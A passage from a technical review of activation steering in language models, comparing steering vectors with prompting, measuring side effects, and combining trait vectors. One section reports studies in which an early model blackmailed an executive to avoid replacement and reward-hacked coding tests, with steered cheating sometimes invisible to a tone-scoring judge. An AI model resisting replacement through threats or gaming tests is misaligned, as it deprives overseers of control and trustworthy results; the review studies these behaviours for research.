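In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method tries to bring the concept into the answer. A judge model gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: how well the answer includes the concept (c), how well it follows the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

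3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A fluent answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction gets 2, 0 and 2 points and scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. The researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others.

The detection test measures whether a method can recognise the concept in new text, including difficult cases where a related word appears with another meaning.

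| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning, LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning, all weights (smaller model only) | 0.676 | – |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| Trained direction, ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
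| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights, while LoReFT trains a small adjustment to the activations. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and these prompts steered better than every other method. Difference of means was the best at detecting concepts, but its steering score was only about a quarter of the score for prompting.

Probes again detected the concept well but steered poorly. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept made detection much better but steering slightly worse.

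ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the example answers more likely. It scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, so a single direction can do better than the usual subtraction. At its better layer in the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633, close to prompting's 0.698. Prompting gained much more from the larger model than steering did, scoring about 1.07 there against at most 0.63 for ReFT-r1.

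AxBench provides limited evidence about steering traits, for two reasons. Its concepts come from feature labels, many of which describe particular words or topics, and putting the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer is a different task from making the answer more cautious. The training examples may also have put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers that contained the concept, while the model being steered wrote the ones that did not, so the vector probably includes some of the difference between the two models' styles.

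#### Better-chosen features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench used the wrong sparse autoencoder features. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, while others mainly affect the output, and few do both. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strength did not make the model write "primary", and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another feature promoted the word "hair", and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

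To find features of the second kind, the researchers amplify a feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They then look at the 20 words that the feature's direction should promote most and find the one the model now ranks highest. The feature's output score is approximately

(1 − r/V) × p,

where r is that word's rank, p is its probability and V is the number of words in the vocabulary. The "hair" feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature almost 0. The check takes one run of the model per feature and needs no examples of the concept.

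| Method, in the larger Gemma model | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, output score of 0.1 or more | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The selected features scored close to LoRA but only about half as high as prompting. Selection explains only part of the gain. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement was there before Arad and colleagues removed any features, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the judge's scores varied. The method also doesn't help when a concept has no good feature. Its best scores leave out every concept whose feature failed the check, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts.

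Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute steering's weak results to inaccurate feature labels. They matched features to the tags people had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA on several forums. Removing the output score from the selection made little difference, so an accurate label may matter as much as a direct check of a feature's effect. But prompting also improved with the simpler labels and still outperformed steering overall.

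Researchers are still working on feature selection, as in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026). Well-chosen features can steer about as well as light fine-tuning on some concepts, but a good prompt still works best on AxBench's task of bringing a named concept into an answer.

### Beating a prompt on the trait alone

A steering method can produce the intended trait better than a prompt does and still be the worse choice. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour in plain language, and the tool generates contrasting examples, finds the sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them and sets new values for those features.

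The researchers asked for 14 behaviours, such as being humorous, concise or empathetic, while two Llama models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. A judge model scored the behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Neither | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.33 | 2.24 | 46% |
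| Llama 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 53% |
| Llama 70B | Neither | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |
| Llama 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points in the smaller model and by more than 13 in the larger one. Formatting may explain some of the drop, since the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model left out the required answer tag. But the smaller model's coherence score was 2.24, so many of its answers had problems beyond formatting.

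The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. Under Auto Steer, the smaller model answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly when steered to be concise, but only 32 per cent when steered to be humorous. The average behaviour score was 3.33, but individual scores clustered at 1 and 5, so steering usually either worked completely or failed completely.

This test is a good reason to be wary of default settings, but it doesn't show how well steering can work. Sprejer and colleagues used only the steering strength that Goodfire recommends. A developer who followed the test plan would have rejected that strength for the smaller model and tried a lower one. The prompt was also weak, since it barely changed the larger model's behaviour. A better comparison would lower the steering strength until the steered model is as accurate as the prompted one, then compare their trait scores.

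Bas and Novak's results raise the same problem. Each of their prompts was a single line, such as one telling the model that it was a given character.

| Kind of behaviour | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering slightly beat the prompt on the first two kinds, but its outputs were on average much less coherent (49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting) and less relevant (44.0, compared with around 80). These averages appear to include steering strengths that no developer would choose, so they probably overstate how much steering reduces coherence and relevance.

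Bas and Novak think the pattern across the rows arises because steering can change a model's general manner but can't supply the knowledge needed to play Marie Curie. That seems plausible, because a prompt that names Curie helps the model recall facts about her. Their explanation suggests that helpfulness, verbosity and caution are among the better candidates for steering, because they are matters of manner. But they steered only at layer 15, and other layers might have worked better for the characters.

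### When to use steering as well as a prompt

Small models benefit most from steering because they follow prompts less well. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, Llama 1B's summaries of news articles had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt, on a scale where 0 is neutral. The average was 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism, 0.20 with steering at strength 1 and 0.79 with steering at strength 2. In larger models, prompts controlled the summaries about as well as steering did and had almost no effect on quality.

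A weak vector can also strengthen a prompt. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move the average sentiment by 0.5, while steering combined with a prompt needed a strength of only 0.5. Braun and colleagues found that this combination gave the best balance between control and quality at moderate strengths. Steering too strongly can undo the benefit, as when Auto Steer combined with a prompt was still much less accurate than the prompt alone.

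Steering has a clearer advantage when the prompt causes the unwanted behaviour. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector worked even when the system prompt told the model to deceive, and capping the Assistant Axis blocked many jailbreaks. An added instruction might not override the ones already in the prompt. Steering may also help in long conversations, where models can drift away from their instructions, because a vector acts on every new token, but none of the comparisons with prompting described here tested this.

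A prompt is better for one-off requests and detailed instructions because it needs no contrast set and no access to the model's activations. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "*controlled* damage" and consider it more useful in research than in a product. Researchers can use steering to test whether a feature's label is right. If a feature is correctly labelled "baseball", for example, steering with it should produce text about baseball.

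A developer who wants shorter or more cautious answers should start with a prompt and revise it until the answers stop improving. If they still fall short, the developer can add a steering vector at low strength and keep it only if it makes answers on the real task shorter or more cautious without reducing accuracy enough to matter.

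## Side effects and steering several traits at once

A steering vector for one trait usually changes others too. Some of these side effects are easy to guess, such as concise answers seeming less expert, but developers who test only for the ones they expect will miss many. Side effects also make it hard to steer two traits at once, because each vector may change the trait the other is meant to control.

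### A table of effects among 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measures how steering one behaviour changes many others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 67 behaviours studied include thoroughness, minimal answers, empathy, strictness in refusing and writing tests for code.

For each behaviour, they computed a difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one layer near the middle of the model. They kept a vector only if it significantly changed its target behaviour in the intended direction. This left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen, and they measured how each one affected every behaviour on the full list.

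Because a side effect can appear only when the prompt allows it, the researchers used six sets of 16 prompts, covering ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline harmful requests. For each vector, they found the range of strengths that kept the text fluent, picked five strengths within it and had the model write four answers to each prompt at each strength. A judge model scored every answer for every behaviour, usually from 1 to 4.

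They then fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt, averaged the slopes over the 96 prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the range of usable strengths. For example, if a score rises by 5 points per unit of strength and the usable strengths run from −0.04 to 0.04, the total change is 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 points. The whole table required about 128,000 answers per model.

Depending on the model, 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so each vector had about 22 to 33 side effects. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. Some side effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector for clear policy explanations raised initiative (volunteering help the user did not ask for) by 1.09 points, and a vector for minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92.

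A single pattern, a contrast between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64 per cent of the variance in the table. Vectors that increased initiative also tended to increase examples and step-by-step teaching, and to reduce minimal answers and punchy writing. Length alone explained at most 19 per cent of the effects. In unsteered answers the main pattern explained only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance, so the judge was not simply scoring these behaviours alike.

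A developer can therefore learn a lot by first checking whether a vector makes answers more or less elaborate. But that check isn't enough, because about half of the significant effects changed little when the researchers removed the pattern. In the Gemma models, more than half of the total effect on core safety behaviours lay outside that pattern.

### Why cosine similarity is a poor guide

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer has room for caveats, while the model stops sooner after disclosing uncertainty. Of the trait pairs in which steering each trait significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs like these.

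Developers sometimes estimate side effects from the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. But cosine similarity is symmetric:

cos(v₁, v₂) = cos(v₂, v₁).

Cosine similarity gives the same prediction for both effects, so it must get one of them wrong whenever their signs differ. In Ong and colleagues' tests, plain cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions at most 23 per cent. The best version also differed between models, so a developer could not have picked it without measuring the side effects first.

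Steering a harmless trait can also weaken a model's refusals, as Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They attribute this to overlap between the steering vector and the model's refusal directions, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusals. Until this disagreement is resolved, a developer should measure refusals directly.

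### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues' own forecasts treat the two behaviours in a pair differently. They represent the behaviour being steered by its steering vector v₁, and the behaviour that might change by a probe r₂ that recognises it at a layer four or five layers later. A matrix W, fitted to ordinary activations, estimates what a change at the first layer will look like at the later one. The forecast is

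(Wv₁) · r₂.

Suppose W turns the thoroughness vector into (1, 0) and the uncertainty vector into (0, 1). The thoroughness probe has weights (1, −0.5) and the uncertainty probe has weights (0.4, 1). Steering towards thoroughness should then raise uncertainty by 0.4, while steering towards uncertainty should lower thoroughness by 0.5. The two forecasts can differ in sign because they use different vectors and probes.

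Fitting the probes and the matrix took only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose side effects they had held out, limiting the test to the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect well. Among the tenth of forecasts with the largest predicted effects, the method got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign.

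The advantage over cosine similarity is less clear. On their largest predictions, the forecasts got the sign right in 68, 78 and 71 per cent of cases in the three models, compared with 66, 75 and 67 per cent for plain cosine similarity. The difference was not statistically significant in any single model. However, the forecasts ranked a new vector's side effects better, with average rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28. They also cover behaviours that have no working steering vector.

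Forecasting the size of an effect was harder. A developer who checked only the top tenth of forecasts would find about a fifth of the largest side effects, and checking the top half would find about two-thirds. Ranking behaviours by how much they change under other vectors worked better. Copying the measured side effects of the most similar existing vector also gave better rankings, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.52. Both methods require a table of side effects already measured for other vectors, so a team that often steers the same model may find it worth building a small one.

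All of these results depend on the judge model. A second judge from another model family gave similar scores. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's ordering and the judge's met the study's standard for agreement on only four behaviours. The forecasts are therefore a reasonable way to decide what to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

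### Off-target effects of features

Steering with sparse autoencoder features has side effects too. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political views in Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to general knowledge scores with any feature, but stronger steering lowered them sharply.

Even within that range, the effects did not always match the features' labels. One feature was active in discussions of gender bias. Increasing its strength from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature isn't necessarily active in text about age. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration increased it by only 3.9. Arad and colleagues later found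 the same mismatch between the text that activates a feature and the text it produces.

Some broad effects were beneficial. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested, without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. In preliminary experiments, prompts had side effects comparable to those of steering, so a fair test compares a steering vector with a prompt that achieves the same change. The study covered only 29 of millions of features and relied on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how common such effects are in written answers.

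A single overall score can hide side effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones.

Goyal and Daumé propose checking three things: general abilities and fluency, behaviours closely related to the target, and whether those related behaviours remain intact when the inputs change. For a verbosity vector, a developer could check mathematics scores, then thoroughness, then thoroughness again on unfamiliar kinds of question. The second check is easy to forget, but Ong and colleagues' table suggests that a verbosity vector will have its largest side effects on related behaviours, such as giving examples and showing initiative.

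### Adding two vectors

The simplest way to steer two traits is to add both vectors. If u₁ and u₂ have length 1, the steered activation is

x + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂.

If two unit vectors u₁ and u₂ have a cosine similarity of c, adding them at strengths α₁ and α₂ changes the reading along u₁ by α₁ + cα₂ and the reading along u₂ by α₂ + cα₁. With c = 0.6 and both strengths at 2, each reading rises by 3.2 instead of 2. A developer who wants more of the first trait and less of the second might use strengths of 2 and −2, but the readings would change by only 0.8 and −0.8.

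The right choice of strengths can correct for this. Raising the first reading by 2 while leaving the second unchanged takes strengths of 3.125 and −1.875, and moves the activation a distance of 2.5. With c = 0.9, the distance would be about 4.6. Separating two traits therefore takes a larger push when their directions are nearly parallel, and a larger push is more likely to damage the text. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) addresses this by transforming the activation space so that the directions are at right angles.

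Another option is to orthogonalise the vectors by removing the part of the second that lies along the first, using the same subtraction that removes a known topic. If the first vector, u₁, is (1, 0) and the second is (0.6, 0.8), the second becomes (0, 0.8). Adding the new vector no longer changes the reading along u₁. The correction works only one way, however, because adding u₁ still raises the reading along the original second direction by 0.6.

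Subbiah and colleagues compared orthogonalising with three other methods for combining their writing-style vectors. The first applies each vector at its best layer, and the second averages the vectors after multiplying each by its best strength. The third scales every vector to length 1, averages them and applies one shared strength. The table shows average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for steering two styles at once.

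| Method | Qwen, trait | Qwen, coherence | Llama, trait | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average, individual strengths | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average, equal lengths, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average, equal lengths, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method lowered the trait scores by at least 15 points compared with steering one style at a time. Only the equal-length averages kept coherence above 75 in both models. The other methods used strengths chosen for each vector alone. At those strengths, many answers were presumably close to the limit of coherence, so adding a second vector could easily push them past it.

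The table does not isolate the effect of orthogonalising. When two vectors had different best layers, both orthogonalising and averaging with individual strengths reverted to using separate layers, so the first three rows partly reflect the same method.

The researchers then combined up to four vectors on summaries and emails. Trait scores kept falling as vectors were added, and with four, most methods averaged zero or less on a scale from −2 to 2. Coherence also fell, except with the equal-length averages, where it rose. Averaging explains the rise, because the shared strength stayed the same while each vector's share of it fell from a half with two vectors to a quarter with four. If the vectors are at right angles, the total push also shrinks, from 0.71 to 0.5 times the shared strength. A developer who adds a trait therefore has to tune the strength again.

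*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It found that adding vectors works reliably if each has the right layer and strength, and works better when the vectors are nearly at right angles. Its experiments included combining a choice of language with conciseness, which are much less alike than many pairs of writing styles. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, the result of steering a pair of traits also depended on whether each was one the model shows by default, such as respectfulness, or one that steering brings out, such as exaggeration.

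*ORBIT* (2026) rotates the activation within the space spanned by the steering vectors instead of adding the vectors to it. Rotation preserves the activation's length, which should prevent some of the damage from strong steering, but it doesn't by itself stop one trait from affecting another.

### Are personality traits independent enough to add?

Researchers disagree about whether the directions for the Big Five personality traits are independent enough to combine. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe them as roughly at right angles to each other and treat them as parts that a developer can add and subtract. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Some of their vectors overlap, such as "nervous" and "careless", but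 they argue that the resulting side effects are predictable.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, measured all five traits every time they steered one. They made the directions exactly orthogonal, using a method that treats all five equally. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B with these directions. Each number is the difference in a judge's score, on a 1–5 scale, between steering towards a trait and steering away from it.

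| Steered trait | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Openness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −2.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Neuroticism | −1.6 | 3.3 | −3.1 | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 2.4 | −3.1 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Openness | 3.0 | −3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.1 | −2.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Steering openness changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than openness itself. The original, overlapping directions gave similar results, so orthogonalising did little to separate the traits. Orthogonalising also seemed to make the text less fluent, although the comparison figures came from an earlier study by the same group.

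Orthogonal vectors can still interfere because later layers transform them. In Ong and colleagues' formula, the side effect depends on the product of Wv₁ and the probe for the other trait, which need not be zero when the original vectors are orthogonal. The traits may also be linked in the text the models learned from, where open people may often be sociable and calm too. A judge model could share these associations and exaggerate the overlap.

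The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Adding vectors can move both intended traits even if it also moves the other three, and Feng and colleagues' main tests of addition focus on the intended ones. Their subtraction result is harder to reconcile with Bhandari and colleagues' table. If the effects in the table were additive, steering towards extraversion and away from agreeableness would change extraversion by only 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6. The teams built their vectors differently, which may explain the discrepancy, but a developer shouldn't assume that a combination will work because it worked in another set-up.

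#### Training each vector with the others in place

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at once, which is an especially difficult combination. In Bhandari and colleagues' table, steering towards extraversion reduces neuroticism, and vice versa.

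Their method trains the probes in sequence, the first on ordinary activations and each later one on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations steered by the earlier vectors at random strengths. The later probes therefore learn to recognise their trait even when the earlier vectors have shifted the activations. The table shows trait scores from 1 to 5 and perplexity (lower is better).

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
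|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Probes trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Probes trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| In sequence, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Training in sequence moved all three traits much further and did less damage to the text. The choice of layers mattered just as much, since the method achieved almost nothing when applied at random layers. The evidence covers only one combination of traits and very short answers to a personality questionnaire.

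Hoppe and colleagues attribute the improvement to the lower cosine similarity between their vectors. Bhandari and colleagues' results suggest that this can't fully explain it. Training each probe on activations like those it would be used on may matter more.

#### Finding one direction for both traits

A developer can also extract a single direction for a pair of traits instead of combining two separate ones. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, using eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as examining the logic of an idea and exploring new possibilities. The theory has little scientific support, and the researchers use it only for labels.

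Researchers had models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and answer a questionnaire that scored each tendency. To find a joint direction for two tendencies, they added the two scores, selected the characters with the ten highest and ten lowest totals, and computed a difference of means from the models' answers in those roles. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the joint direction for logic and possibilities changed both scores.

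They then looked for the weights w₁ and w₂ that brought a sum of the two single directions closest to the joint one:

u₁₂ ≈ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

The joint direction has length 1, and a leftover of 0 would mean the sum matches it exactly. Over 12 pairs, the leftover averaged 0.38 in Llama, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. It was 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38 when the researchers instead used single directions for unrelated tendencies. A leftover of 0.38 means the sum accounts for about 86 per cent of the joint direction's squared length (1 − 0.38²), compared with about 41 per cent for a leftover of 0.77.

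The single directions therefore capture much of the joint direction, but not all of it. Part of the remainder could be noise, because each group contained only ten characters. Zai and colleagues did not test whether steering with the fitted sum changes behaviour as much as steering with the joint direction, which is what a developer would most want to know.

For a fixed combination, such as concise and cautious answers, a joint direction is worth trying because it has only one strength to tune. The developer would contrast answers that are both concise and cautious with answers that are neither. However, they could no longer adjust the two traits separately, and every new combination would need its own contrast set.

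## Steering relations between concepts

Developers sometimes want to control a relation, such as which of two conflicting instructions a model should follow, rather than a property of its answer like verbosity or caution. Researchers can read several kinds of relation from activations, but have had less success changing them.

| Relation | Example | Detected? | Changed by steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
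| Similarity and opposition | Joy is close to excitement and opposed to sadness | Yes | No, though steering can move a model from one opposite towards the other |
| Category and member | Dogs are animals | Yes | Sometimes, for one member at a time |
| Link | Paris is the capital of France | Yes, for many links | Yes, in some models |
| Attribute of one person | Anna is angry and Ben is calm | Only indirectly | Partly, by steering only some tokens |
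| Priority | The system prompt's instruction overrides the user's | Yes | Partly, in one model |

### Why one vector is not enough

When a developer adds the same vector v to every activation, the difference between any two activations stays the same:

(x + v) − (y + v) = x − y.

Adding the same vector v to every activation can't capture most relations between concepts. A vector that turned every word into its opposite would have to take "hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot", so adding it twice would have to change nothing, which is possible only if v is zero. A vector that took musicians to their instruments would have to move all trumpeters to the same point, but adding v leaves them as far apart as before. Adding an anger vector throughout a story about Anna and Ben pushes both towards anger equally, so it can't make only Anna angry. Similarly, a vector for answering in JSON favours the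 system prompt or the user, depending on which asks for JSON, so it can't make the model consistently put the system prompt first.

Categories are an exception. Steering towards "animal" should make "cat" and "parrot" more likely by the same amount, and a fixed vector can do that.

Later layers can still respond to the same vector differently in different contexts, and some of the methods below depend on this. Others use a matrix, or add the vector only at certain tokens. Conditional steering also avoids the problem.

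### Similarity and opposition among emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues, whose emotion detector came up earlier, also compared their 171 emotion vectors with each other. The vectors for fear and anxiety had a high cosine similarity, as did those for joy and excitement, while the similarity between joy and sadness was negative.

Some emotion vectors point in opposite directions only because the researchers subtracted the average activation over all emotions. If the average activations for joy and sadness were (5, 1) and (5, −1), their cosine similarity would be 0.92, because both contain a large part common to all emotional text. Subtracting an overall average of (5, 0) would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

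The main direction of variation among the vectors ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and accounted for 26 per cent of the variance. It correlated at r = 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Another direction, accounting for 15 per cent, resembled arousal, or how intense an emotion is (r = 0.66). Psychologists often describe human emotions with the same two axes. The researchers don't find this surprising, since a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same pattern.

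#### What steering with emotions changes

The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. They had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities with high "blissful" readings tended to have high scores (r = 0.71), and those with high "hostile" readings tended to have low scores (r = −0.74).

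Next, they added an emotion vector at the tokens describing half of the activities and had the model choose again. The blissful vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the hostile vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would now pick a steered activity over a previously equally popular unsteered one about 77 per cent of the time with the blissful vector and 15 per cent with the hostile one. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's reading and the model's preferences predicted the effect of steering well (r = 0.85). Readings were a much better guide to steering here than in Yap's experiment with risk.

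Emotion vectors also changed more serious behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model worked as a company's email assistant. It learned from the emails that another AI system would replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Across scenarios like this, the early version used blackmail 22 per cent of the time, though the released version rarely does. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Moderate anger also increased blackmail, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

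The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, which is known as reward hacking. Adding desperation increased this cheating as much as subtracting calm did, and adding calm reduced it. When the researchers subtracted calm, the model's text was full of outbursts in capital letters. When they added desperation, the text sometimes read as composed and methodical, so a judge model that scores tone would miss the cheating.

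According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a post that summarises the study, the loving, happy and calm vectors were also linked to sycophancy, and suppressing positive emotions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. A developer who adds the calm vector to prevent blackmail should therefore check whether the model also becomes more sycophantic.

These experiments steer the model between opposite emotions, such as joy and sadness, but the emotions remain opposites however far the model moves between them. The experiments also do not show that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) points out that the vectors change the model's output without producing the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that define emotion in living things.

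### Categories and their members

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) began with what a good steering vector should do. A vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing how likely mammals are compared with birds. They proved that if such vectors exist, then

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0.

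The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a part at right angles to it. For example, animal could be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0) and bird (2, 0, 1). The animal vector has a dot product of 4 with both the mammal and bird vectors, so steering with it favours them equally. Mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share the animal part.

The researchers estimated vectors for 957 categories of nouns and verbs in Gemma-2B and got similar results in LLaMA-3-8B. The table shows how much adding a vector changed the log odds between words from two categories, averaged over pairs of words.

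| Vector added | Change between its own two categories | Change between two narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal to reptile: −0.06 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal to food: 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete to player: −0.15 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The average change between mammals and reptiles is close to zero, but the changes have a standard deviation of 1.22 across pairs of words, so steering towards animals multiplies or divides the odds by three or more for many pairs.

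The result also covers only the last layer, where a dot product turns an activation into a score for each word. Park and colleagues could calculate these changes directly from the vectors, so the table doesn't show what steering earlier in the model would do.

#### Is the right angle meaningful?

Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues rescaled the space so that word vectors vary equally in every direction. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this makes almost any two concepts look nearly orthogonal. Even without rescaling, two random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The post reports the same pattern when the method is applied to made-up categories of random objects. It also reports that words for joy clustered around zero on the sadness axis, where one would expect negative values.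 So whether two emotions look like opposites depends partly on how researchers measure them.

Park and colleagues ran a control that partly answers this objection. They estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70 per cent of its words, so that the animal vector no longer included every mammal word. The right angles remained with the real word vectors, but when the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the cosine similarity moved to around −0.2. The angles therefore reflect meaning to some extent. But since opposites and nonsense categories can also produce them, a right angle is weak evidence that a model treats one concept as part of another.

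*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) showed that the pattern can also arise just from how often words appear near each other, without any special mechanism for categories. "Tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". For words about organisms, each extra step between two words in the category tree reduced a measure of their co-occurrence to about 29 per cent of its previous value. If co-occurrence falls this way, the main directions of variation must separate broad categories before narrow ones, such as plants from animals and then birds from fish. Nava and Wyart confirmed this in word2vec, a simple word-vector model, and in Gemma 2B.

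#### Moving a member to another category

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested categories of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in the middle layers of newer models. Some of the names spanned several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They fitted a map from a member's activation to its category's activation, then ran the map backwards to get a direction for each category. To move Paris from France to Germany, they subtracted the direction for "part of France" and added the one for "part of Germany". The edit succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

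| Model | Category read correctly | Edit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69–96% | 14–75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53–96% | 12–65% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62–98% | 19–55% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58–90% | 12–55% |

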